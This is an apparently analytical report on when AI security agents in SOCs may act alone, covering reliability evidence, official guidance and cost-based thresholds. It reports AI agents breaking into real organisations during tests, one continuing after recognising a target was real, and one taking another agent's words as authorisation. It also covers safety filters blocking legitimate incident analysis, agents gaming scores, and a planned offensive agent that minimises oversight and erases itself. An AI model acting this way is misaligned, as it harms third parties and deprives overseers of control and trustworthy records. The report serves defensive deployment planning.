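Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most runs may have given Claude no reason to look beyond the test. In two of the three incidents, Claude tried real targets after it had trouble reaching the fictional one. It would be more useful to know how often Claude attacked a real system when it had this trouble, but Anthropic did not publish the number of runs needed to calculate that rate.

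The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8% of runs. That is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. The two rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the models are, because the tests differed and an unsanctioned action is a broader category than a break-in at a real company. With rates this far apart, a SOC can't use either as the rate for its own agent.

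Anthropic considers its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values. This makes them more relevant to ordinary defensive work, since an agent can cause harm while trying to follow its instructions. A security operations center might give its agent a list of company computers that mistakenly includes a supplier's server. If the server shows signs of attack, the agent may isolate it and record that it contained the attack successfully.

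Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the problem. That may be true of the runs in which Claude believed everything was simulated, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but it ran these tests without them, so the incidents can't confirm this.

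### A refusal in the middle of an incident

Safeguards that stop an agent from attacking can also block defensive work. Hugging Face had this problem while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The intruders had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the responders wanted a language model to help reconstruct what happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's.

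The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. It recommends that defenders choose and check such a model before they need it. SANS, a security training organisation, gives the same advice and adds that a procedure for requesting exceptions from the supplier does not replace this preparation.

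This case shows why the average share of blocked requests would be a poor measure of the harm filters do, though one case can't show how often they block defensive work. The blocked requests are likely to be the ones that contain real attacks. Since attacks are rare, a model that refused to examine any of them would still answer nearly every request. The harm would depend on how the SOC's software handled refusals. If it sent refused alerts to an analyst, the SOC would lose time, but if it treated a refusal as "nothing found", it would close the alert for every real attack.

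Downloadable models have their own problems. GLM-5.2's malware labels often changed between runs in Choi's experiment, and its successor, GLM-5.3, resisted prompt injection poorly in Google DeepMind's tests. The logs of an intrusion are an obvious place for an intruder to plant an injection. Hugging Face used its model to analyse an attack the company had already found, and people read the results, which is safer than having the model close alerts unattended.

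### When a model is withdrawn

A supplier can also withdraw a model, as when Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days in 2026. A suspension is obvious, unlike the silent faults at Anthropic in 2025, but every SOC that depends on the model loses it at the same time. Attackers can also learn of the suspension from the announcement.

Eighteen days is too short to prove much about a replacement model. A SOC with 10 attacks a month would see six in that time, and even if the model caught them all, the team could conclude only that its miss rate is below about 39%. Unless the team had already tested a second model, it would have to choose between trusting a barely tested one and returning the work to analysts.

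A pause in training is less disruptive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. Customers may have had to wait longer for an upgrade, but their existing agents could keep working. In September, the company paused tool use by its most capable models, which is a more worrying precedent. If a supplier imposed the same restriction on a SOC's agent, the agent could still summarise an alert but couldn't search a log or isolate a computer.

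A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault should be able to stop its model quickly, and OpenAI's agents would have done less damage if staff had stopped them in June. But when a supplier stops a model, its customers lose service.

### The missing case from a live SOC

As of November 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of a language-model agent in a live SOC missing a real attack or causing an outage. The closest case is the breach at Hugging Face, where language-model triage did flag the compromise. But Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that the company's defences had blocked many earlier attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its disclosure leaves out whether the triage model saw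 the blocked attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether the model, the alerting or the staff were at fault.

The absence of such cases is weak evidence that they don't happen. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April 2026, but the company only found it in late July, after another company's disclosure prompted it to look. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. The public record therefore didn't include these break-ins until July.

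A missed attack in a SOC becomes a case report only if someone discovers the attack, traces it back to an alert that the agent closed, and is willing to publish the mistake. Suppose SOCs discover one in ten of their agents' misses and publish one in fifty of those. On average, it would then take 500 missed attacks to produce one report. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule, finding no reports would be compatible with up to 1,500 missed attacks.

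Organisations that do publish also influence what outsiders can check. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and OpenAI's discovery of the activity on 19 July. The public knows about both mainly from OpenAI's report, which is unusually frank.

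Collections of incidents leave out further detail. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions the three organisations but not the 141,006 runs, so a reader couldn't calculate even a rough rate from it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. They may also have come close together because the first prompted the search that led to the second.

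The lack of reports is somewhat better evidence that agents haven't caused large outages than that they haven't caused small ones, because large outages are hard to hide. If an agent had shut down thousands of computers at once, customers and journalists would probably have noticed, as they did with the CrowdStrike outage. But few SOCs seem to let an agent contain attacks on its own, so agents have had few chances to cause such an outage.

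## Gates that agencies, armed forces and laws already set

Governments and armed forces have set conditions for letting agents act, but most of these concern permissions, supervision and record-keeping. Rabanser and colleagues have proposed reliability thresholds for deployment, but none of the official texts described here sets a maximum error rate. Buyers therefore can't use these texts to decide how reliable an agent must be, and they have little public evidence on how often agents fail in live SOCs.

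### Advice from six agencies

The broadest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They released it in May 2026. The advice isn't binding, and each organisation checks its own compliance.

In the introduction, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out most work in a security operations centre. Security logs are sensitive because they show where employees were and what they did, and sometimes contain passwords. Handling alerts is also risky, because an agent might close one about a real attack.

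Later sections assume that organisations will go further. The agencies want a person to approve any action for which a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. To sort the actions, the agencies suggest rating each by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone can reverse it.

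That rating works well for containment, because it separates isolating a laptop, which is easy to reverse, from wiping it. It works less well for triage. Anyone can reopen a closed alert with a click, but nobody will do so without learning that the agent was wrong to close it. A SOC that rated actions mainly by reversibility could therefore leave its agent free to make the mistakes that are hardest to discover.

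The agencies recommend that organisations increase an agent's autonomy in steps, using "continuous evaluation" to decide when to expand its role and when to cut it back. But they warn that many current evaluations of agent security are sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation that followed the advice would therefore be deciding how much autonomy to give an agent by using tests that the agencies distrust. Until the tests improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

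Some of the recommended controls are weaker than they look. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But agents built on the same model can miss the same attacks, as they did in ALERT-BENCH, and one of OpenAI's agents treated what another agent said as authorisation to attack. The agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. A SOC can arrange this for its own software, but the faults at Anthropic in 2025 arose on the supplier's servers.

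Testers are also advised to sample several answers to the same prompt and select the best, to show everything an agent can do. This measures capability, but a SOC also has to count the bad answers to measure reliability.

### Is low risk the limit or the starting point?

On 24 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice describing the break-in as a warning about autonomous agents. But the agency also called agents a potentially "powerful force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI. It advised them to begin with lower-risk uses and increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature".

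The introduction to the May guidance permits only low-risk tasks, while the July notice treats them as a first step. The July notice also calls for human approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions", which implies that agents will help with them. An agent that prepares to disable an account and waits for an analyst to approve it would fit the July advice but arguably not the May introduction.

Part of the conflict is within the May guidance itself, because its conclusion also describes low-risk tasks as a beginning. The easiest way to reconcile the two documents is to treat low-risk tasks as the current limit, which can move as evidence improves. Neither document explains what evidence would be enough to move it.

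ASD's phrase also joins assurance, which comes from tests and records, with people's confidence, which can grow simply because they haven't seen anything go wrong.

### Qualifying an agent for a soldier's job

US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, has a more concrete procedure. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) reports that by August, 17 "agentic mission elements" were searching the Pentagon's network for threats every day.

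Each agent trains to the same standard as people in the command who do the same job, such as data engineer or host analyst. Accounts differ on how it qualifies. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, on agents having a "job qualification record". TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* calls this "Job Qualification Readiness approval". An approval means that somebody has judged the agent fit to start, whereas a record may only list completed training. Neither article gives a pass mark.

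At Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), a trained agent first works in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. It then moves to the Army's live network, where people watch it. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the command plans to reduce the restrictions on agents gradually as they learn. Ceder reported for Military Times that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. In October 2026, Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop.

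This is a better gate than most because it limits each agent to a narrow job and makes a particular group responsible for deciding whether to widen that job. But the command builds, trains and approves its own agents, and there is no mention of an outside reviewer in the public accounts.

The comparison with human qualification also has limits. An examiner can pass a soldier after relatively few exercises because people who can do those exercises can usually do similar work. An agent that passes the same exercises may still fail when someone renames a log field. Seventeen agents built on one model may also all overlook the same intruder, whereas seventeen soldiers tend to make different mistakes.

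When an agent makes a mistake, its supervisors retrain it and send the new version back to work. A board that counted every successful mission since April could therefore be approving a version that had completed only a few of them.

Human oversight also depends on how much of the agents' work people can check. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that every machine team checks in with its human team daily and that people check the agents' work. He has also said that an agent finished in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 130 working days, so each day of the agent's output equaled 65 days of a person's work. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a reviewer would need six and a half days to check one day's output. Even if few tasks speed up this much, the command must either rely on samples or summaries for the daily check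 on those tasks or assign several reviewers to each agent.

Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents had "strayed to this point". His statement covers whether the agents stayed in scope, but not whether they missed intruders. He also did not say how many missions they had run, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

In August, Eubank said the command had deliberately avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. The Army's evidence may stay valid for longer as a result. If the command hosts the models its agents run on, it can keep a version unchanged until it has tested the next one.

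### Orders to remove obstacles

ARCYBER is taking its gradual approach while under orders to go faster. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a department-wide AI strategy. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth listed the barriers he wanted to remove. They included test and evaluation, and the authority to operate, which is the official permission a system needs to run on a military network.

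GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The board could therefore waive a reliability test that exists only in department policy, and presumably also a rule made by ARCYBER's own governance board. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article from ARCYBER, summed up the strategy as an order to "eliminate bureaucratic blockers".

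The case for adopting AI quickly is serious. In the spring, the Army and a group of technology companies rehearsed a scenario in which an adversary's AI attacked repeatedly, adapting each attack to the Army's defences. According to Breaking Defense, Eubank told reporters that telling people to patch faster is "just unrealistic" against such an opponent. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) quotes him as saying that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has also warned against letting fear slow adoption.

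A gate that keeps an agent out leaves the existing defence in place, and that defence misses attacks too. The Army could reasonably accept an imperfect agent if people are too slow to respond at all. But that is a reason to compare the agent with the existing defence, and comparing them requires the testing that the strategy treats as a barrier. The speed gains that officials announce are not enough for this comparison. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, but it gives no figure for errors.

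Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes an ARCYBER project for offensive agents that "must operate with minimal human oversight", report back as little as possible and erase themselves afterwards. It is not known whether a working version exists. Such an agent would destroy much of the evidence about its own reliability, so its operators might never learn which systems it touched by mistake.

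### The controls in Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to let AI agents respond to attacks on its own network. According to the solicitation quoted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the system is to act through existing security tools when an intruder's behaviour meets "specified thresholds". *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) lists the controls the Army asked for. The system can take seven kinds of action so far, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities.

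| Control | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable confidence thresholds | Stronger responses can require higher confidence | Whether the stated confidence matches how often the system is right |
| Master kill switch | Staff can stop pending actions at the higher tiers within seconds | Actions already completed |
| Undo function | Staff can reverse a command | Harm done before they reverse it |
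| Audit trail | A record of every action | Attacks on which the system took no action |

These are good controls for limiting damage, but the public accounts include no threshold values or maximum error rate. The solicitation calls only for the system to distinguish "intelligently" between real threats and false positives.

An undo function also helps less with some actions than others. Lifting a firewall block restores the connection, but withdrawing a bad patch may not restore the machines it has already crashed, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

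The only performance figure Pugh has given is for detection. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports him saying that Panoptic Junction, an existing Army tool, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. Even if this means that it catches nine in ten attacks, judging whether it should trigger automatic responses also requires its false alarm rate. In the SOC with 10 attacks among 10,000 daily alerts, a 10% false alarm rate would mean that fewer than 1% of the responses were to real attacks.

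Griffin has moved quickly. The solicitation was open for a week in August and drew 108 submissions. On 28 October, Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reported that the Army had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million. The Army has yet to decide which actions the agents may take. Eubank asked whether "we as humans" are ready to let an agent act. That is a question about trust, and people could trust an agent long before it is reliable enough to act.

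### Accrediting a decision

Brian Hermann, who runs cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's network provider, would like to automate 75% to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work. But he told a conference that the department isn't ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale, MeriTalk reported. Officials first need a way to be confident that these could be "accredited decisions" and that an adversary hasn't hijacked them.

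Military accreditation normally applies to a system. Officials examine its design and security controls, then permit it to run. Accrediting an agent this way would establish that its software is secure and has the right permissions, but not that it will isolate the right computer. To accredit its decisions, officials would have to approve a whole class of future choices, most of them about situations nobody has seen.

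Hermann's route begins with an easier step, in which the AI would propose response rules and people would approve each one before it took effect. Ordinary software can then apply an approved rule the same way every time, so variation between the model's runs no longer affects how the rule is applied. A team can also test the rule on old logs before using it. But the approver still has to notice a bad rule before it reaches every machine.

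In the second stage, some AI-written rules would take effect immediately. Hermann acknowledged that this probably wouldn't be perfect and that the department would have to learn how to get there. He didn't specify how low the error rate must be before this stage could begin.

### NIST's voluntary frameworks

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability much as engineers do but sets no numerical threshold for it. The framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

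Two later NIST documents are more relevant to a SOC's work. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI and covers using AI for defence. In January 2026, it released a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a test, run it and report the results. These drafts can help a team test an agent properly and report the results honestly, but they don't set a required score, and NIST doesn't check whether teams follow them.

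### A cybersecurity exception in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has more force because it imposes legal duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. These requirements cover much of what makes an agent stable, but the article sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, they also assess their own compliance.

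Most security agents probably fall outside these duties. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and important digital networks. The Act's introductory text, which guides how courts and regulators read it, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from this category (Recital 55).

Suppose a water company uses one AI system to monitor pressure in its pipes and another to watch its network for intruders. The pressure monitor is a safety component and has to meet Article 15. The intrusion monitor is not a safety component, because the exception depends on what a component is for rather than how much harm it can do. This holds even if the intrusion monitor has permission to cut a pump's controller off from the network, and doing so by mistake could leave customers without water just as a failed pressure monitor could.

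The exclusion doesn't cover a product that also helps to run the pumps, because that product isn't used solely for cybersecurity. A tool intended to evaluate employees' behaviour at work could count as high-risk under a different heading, which may matter for systems that look for disloyal insiders. But Article 15 would not require an ordinary triage agent to perform consistently, and its maker would not have to declare a miss rate. A buyer who wants that figure has to ask for it in the contract. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

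### Access programmes check the customer

AI developers also set gates for models with strong cyber skills, because the skills that help a defender find a weakness also help an attacker use it. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes OpenAI's TAC programme, through which CrowdStrike added the GPT-5.4-Cyber model to its security platform. OpenAI verifies the identity of organisations that want to use the model, then grants them different levels of access.

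Checking customers' identities can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals. It may also help defenders whose requests would otherwise be blocked, as Hugging Face's were. But an identity check doesn't show whether the model will reach the same verdict twice, resist an injected cover story or stay in scope, and it doesn't help an analyst find the wrong verdicts. Tech Jack Solutions considers control of access more important than the model's capability because it expects AI triage to produce more output than analysts can review, but knowing who the customer is doesn't reduce the number of outputs to review.

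Approval for a higher level of access could even make reliability more important, if it comes with fewer filters to stop an agent that goes wrong. When agents broke into real organisations during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the models' users were the developers themselves or their contractors, so an identity check would have approved them all.

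## What a gate should require

Without an official limit on errors, an organisation has to decide what evidence it needs before letting an agent act. Researchers, agencies and companies have published different views on when to allow this, partly because they have different actions in mind.

### Four positions on timing

Rabanser and colleagues come closest to arguing that organisations should wait. They suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a sandboxed pilot, much as aviation systems must be certified before they enter service. Their best argument is that once an agent acts without review, nobody is there to catch its errors. But while an organisation waits, its existing defence goes on missing attacks, and a change of model can make the evidence out of date before it is complete.

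The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies prefer small steps within hard limits. Hard limits hold even when a reliability estimate is wrong. If an agent can isolate no more than 20 laptops a day and each mistake costs $2,000, its wrong isolations can't cost more than $40,000 a day. But a team learns from a small step only if it notices the failures, and it rarely discovers missed attacks.

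Others want defenders to adopt AI at once. In June 2026 the heads of the same six agencies wrote, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), that attackers already use AI to move faster and that defenders must do the same. The US cyber strategy quoted by Cyber Daily promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns of a "limited window" for strengthening defences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations had joined the appeal. The opinion piece by the vendor Exaforce in Help Net Security says customers had concluded that waiting would leave alerts uninvestigated while attackers got faster.

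These arguments justify less autonomy than they seem to. Most of the practical steps in the agencies' statement, such as faster patching and tighter access controls, don't require an agent that can act. The open letter asks organisations to verify their fixes without disrupting essential services. Unread alerts are a good reason to let an agent read them, since it may find attacks that would otherwise be missed, but they don't justify letting it switch off a server. The attackers' speed is a better argument for automatic containment, though its strength depends on how much damage an attacker does while an analyst is still reading the alert.

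Some would permanently bar models from taking actions that nobody can undo. The six agencies instead rely on human approval, even for a request to delete logs. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos takes a similar view of decisions that could endanger people. Testing can seldom show that catastrophic errors are rare enough, so a person should be accountable for each decision.

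The main reply is that failing to act can be irreversible too, because nobody can take back stolen data. Bugal describes a way to reduce this conflict. The system stops a suspicious process from spreading, or prevents a user from opening new sessions, while analysts investigate. These actions can be undone, and they give a person time to decide whether to take an irreversible one.

### A threshold from costs

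Much of this disagreement disappears once each action has a price. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) argued that a detector should choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, which is often different from the one least likely to be wrong. Suppose that a wrong containment costs $D$, an uncontained attack costs $L$, and the probability of an attack is $p$. Acting costs $(1-p)D$ on average and doing nothing costs $pL$, so acting is cheaper when

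$$p > \frac{D}{D+L}.$$

Using one confidence threshold for every action would be a mistake, because some wrong actions cost much more than others. Take a hypothetical attack that would cost $200,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $2,000, isolation is justified when the probability of an attack is above about 1%. If wrongly isolating a central server costs $500,000, the probability has to be above about 71%.

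$L$ must be the loss that containment prevents. Isolating a server takes it offline even if the attack is real. If that outage costs $500,000 either way, isolating the server to prevent a $200,000 loss always loses money. In a staffed SOC, the alternative to acting is usually to wait for an analyst, so $L$ should include only the damage done during the wait. If an attacker does $20,000 of damage in the half hour before an analyst looks, the threshold for the laptop rises from 1% to about 9%. In the SOC with 10 attacks a day, almost exactly that share of flagged alerts are real attacks, so isolating at once would cost about as much as waiting. If attackers worked faster, isolating at once would cost less than waiting.

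Few organisations know these costs. *Survivor* (2019), a system for responding to intrusions, assumes that organisations lack accurate asset values and records of past attacks, and ranks costs with words such as "low" and "high". A team can still try a range of values for $L$. If $L$ is between $50,000 and $1 million, the threshold for the laptop stays between 0.2% and 4%, so isolating it on modest suspicion is sensible across the whole range. The threshold for the server runs from 33% to 91%, so that decision depends almost entirely on the team's guess at $L$.

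The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose an agent isolates central servers when it reports 90% confidence, but only 60% of those cases are attacks. For every 100 isolations, the 40 mistakes cost $20 million and the 60 correct ones save $12 million, a net loss of $8 million. If the 90% had been accurate, the organisation would have gained $13 million.

Calibration on a test may not carry over to a live network, because attacks are usually much rarer there. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts came from attacks. Evidence that justified 90% confidence there would justify only about 4% in a SOC where 10 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks. Four percent confidence is enough to justify isolating a laptop if nobody is on duty, but far too little to justify isolating the server.

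The formula fails when one error affects many machines at once. Suppose a routine software update looks suspicious on 1,000 laptops, and the agent puts the probability of an attack at 5% for each. Each isolation passes the 1% threshold on its own, but every laptop runs the same update, so the agent is making a single decision. If isolating all the laptops would stop the company and cost $20 million, and the attack would cost $5 million, the threshold for that decision is 80%. The CrowdStrike outage showed that one error can disable many machines, so teams should not assume that errors are independent.

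Attackers who know the threshold can also exploit it by staying just below it, or by planting enough evidence to push a server above it so that the defender causes the outage. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) deals with attackers who try to stay undetected. It finds the lowest-cost thresholds that keep the damage from even the worst attack within a set limit, then searches for the best limit. A SOC that can't do this calculation can still decide how much damage it could tolerate and restrict the agent accordingly.

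### An illustrative gate for four actions

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a paper on a security agent, lists five questions that security chiefs ask before they authorise one: how much harm false positives will cause, whether the organisation can reverse an action, how to test containment safely, how to satisfy auditors and when a person must step in. The gate below covers all five, as well as missed attacks, which are not on the list.

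| Requirement | Close an alert | Isolate a laptop | Disable an administrator's account | Act on an outside network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation level | Act alone on approved alert types | Act alone | Act on approval | Advise |
| Error that matters most | Missing an attack | Isolating many healthy laptops | Locking out the people who run the response | Hitting the wrong target |
| Evidence required | No misses in 300 varied attacks | At least 15 real attacks among 100 proposed isolations | No wrong proposals in 60 harmless cases | No test result is enough; a person checks each target |
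| Limit on rate and reach | No critical systems; pause if closures of one type double in a day | 5 an hour, 20 a day | One account at a time, never the emergency account | No credentials or network route to the target |
| Rollback | Keep logs for 90 days; recheck similar closures after a miss | Analyst reviews within 30 minutes and can release the laptop | Emergency account restores access | Assume there is none |

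All the numbers in the table are illustrative. Statistics only determines what each test would support. Missing none of 300 attacks supports a miss rate below 1%, and raising no false alarms in 60 harmless cases supports a false alarm rate below 5%. If 15 of 100 proposed isolations turn out to involve real attacks, that supports the claim that more than 9% of isolations are justified, which is the threshold for isolating a laptop when an analyst could look within half an hour.

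On cost alone, the requirement for closing alerts could be much looser. If an analyst's half hour costs $40, reading everything the agent closes in the large SOC would cost about $396,000 a day. An agent with a 20% miss rate would leave two attacks among those alerts, at a cost of $400,000, so it would roughly break even. The gate requires a 1% miss rate because that calculation assumes misses are random, but an attacker who finds a kind of attack the agent misses can repeat it. For alerts that nobody reads now, missing none of 30 attacks might be enough, provided analysts can still search the alerts later.

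The gate requires approval before an agent disables an administrator's account, even though the action is reversible and the cost formula might well allow the agent to do it alone. A mistake during an incident could lock out the person who would correct it. The action is also rare, so an approver has time to read each proposal.

Operations on outside networks are few and varied, so a team can't collect enough comparable trials to estimate an error rate. Pan and colleagues recommend blocking network access by default and listing the permitted targets. They also recommend checking every consequential action against the original authorisation, because permissions can become unclear as one agent hands work to another. A military unit with legal authority to attack a network could move such operations up to "act on approval", with a person confirming each target, but its agents' sandbox results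 would not justify going further.

Some designs for other fields have a similar structure. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on running computer networks, defines each level of autonomy as a contract that covers permitted tools, required evidence, rollback and audit. At the highest level, the agent repairs faults by itself, but it can take only a narrow set of actions and only so often.

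### From replay to limited autonomy

A team can collect the evidence in stages, with less at risk in the early ones. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* sensibly requires that, at every stage, the agent be unable to certify its own evidence or approve its own promotion. Evidence can come from protected logs, hidden tests and human reviewers, but not from the agent's own summary of its successes.

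The first stage is replay. The team runs the agent several times on each of many past cases, rewording some log lines and making some tools fail. An agent that keeps changing its verdict on the same case, or misses well-known attacks, fails this stage within hours, without harming anyone. Replay gives little evidence of how the agent would handle attacks that the SOC never noticed.

The next stage is silent running, in which the agent judges the same live alerts as the analysts, who don't see its verdicts. Hiding the verdicts keeps the comparison fair, since analysts in Bono's phishing trial missed far more attacks after seeing a false "not malicious" verdict. The team also slips staged attacks into the stream to measure how many each side misses. If the analysts miss 20% and the agent misses 10%, a trial with 200 staged attacks has about a four in five chance of showing a statistically significant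 difference.

In the third stage, the agent prepares real actions and an analyst approves each one. This shows whether the tools isolate the right machine and the rollback works. The approvals are poor evidence of the agent's judgment unless the team knows that the approvers are paying attention. Weber and Taneja (2026) point out in *The Digital Apprentice* that a low rate of corrections can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend planting known errors from time to time. A team could mix in one wrong proposal for every 20 real ones and count as evidence only the periods in which approvers catch most of the planted errors.

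Weber and Taneja also require that, before an agent is promoted, its correction rate be low and lower than it was three test periods earlier, and that a person authorise the promotion. Taken literally, the second condition would prevent the promotion of an agent that had needed no corrections from the start. A fixed standard is simpler and doesn't penalise an agent for starting well. Their pilot measured the quality of a model's written answers and did not test the promotion rule.

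The agent then acts alone on one type of action at a time, within limits such as those in the table. PCQuest's interview with Bugal calls for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions especially closely in the first 90 to 180 days. That is a reasonable period for finding faults, but a SOC with 10 attacks a month would see only 30 to 60 attacks. Catching all 30 would support a miss rate below 10%, and catching all 60 would support one below 5%.

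Analysts should continue the blind audit for as long as the agent works, rereading some of its closed alerts without seeing its verdicts. Where attacks are too rare for a random sample to be useful, the team should favour the closures most likely to be wrong, such as those that followed a search that returned nothing. The team should also keep staging attacks. Six a week is about 300 a year, enough to renew the claim of a 1% miss rate annually if the agent doesn't change in that time.

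### Demotion and expiry

Promotion should be slow and require a signature, while demotion should be automatic. In *Soei* (2026), a framework for programming agents, an agent loses a level when replayed tests or live results push a measure past its limit, for example after a model upgrade. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) uses patterns of human overrides to trigger a review and possible demotion. That trigger works while people are watching, but they have fewer chances to override an agent that acts alone, so a SOC would have to rely more on staged attacks and audits.

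Demoting an agent after a single miss would be too strict, because even an agent with half the permitted miss rate would usually miss at least one of 300 attacks. Software teams deal with the same problem through an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, the team stops releasing new features and works on stability.

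A SOC could let its agent miss two of every 100 staged attacks, and require approval for its actions again after a third miss. That rule would demote an agent with a 0.5% miss rate in about 1.4% of sets of 100 attacks, and one with a 5% miss rate in 88%. For laptops, the limit could be 20 wrong isolations a month, or $40,000. The limit for severe failures should be zero. One action outside the authorised scope is enough to stop the agent, because the next might be far worse.

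Expiry can follow the logic of a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Pan and colleagues propose a similar document for AI, the reliability case, which also lists the events that require fresh evidence. For laptop isolation, it would include the claim about justified isolations, the 100 proposals used to support it and the exact version of the agent that made them. This record makes it harder to keep relying on a test of an older model. The periods in the next table are illustrative too.

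| Change | What expires | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | All evidence of the agent's judgment | Replay and silent running, with the old version on duty if the supplier still offers it |
| Edited instructions or a new tool | Evidence for the actions affected | Replay through both versions, then a week of approvals |
| Routine update to a list of attackers' addresses | Nothing | Normal monitoring |
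| Six months with no announced change | Permission to act alone | A new set of staged attacks |

The last row is there because suppliers can change a service without knowing it, as Anthropic did in 2025, and because attackers change their methods. Retesting need not take long, since an agent can replay 300 attacks in about five hours. Silent running takes longer, so a team that wants to change models often should always have the next candidate running silently.

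### Gamed scores and tired approvers

Teams can game any threshold. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults could create a false sense of security. An agent that escalates everything misses no attacks, so a gate for closing alerts also has to limit escalations. Repeated attempts at the test are harder to spot. If a team tries ten versions of an agent, each with a true miss rate of 1% and each on 299 fresh attacks, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. Someone outside the team should therefore hold the test cases and record every attempt. Even then, attackers may find a weakness that the test cases don't cover, so the limits on rate and reach should stay after the agent has passed.

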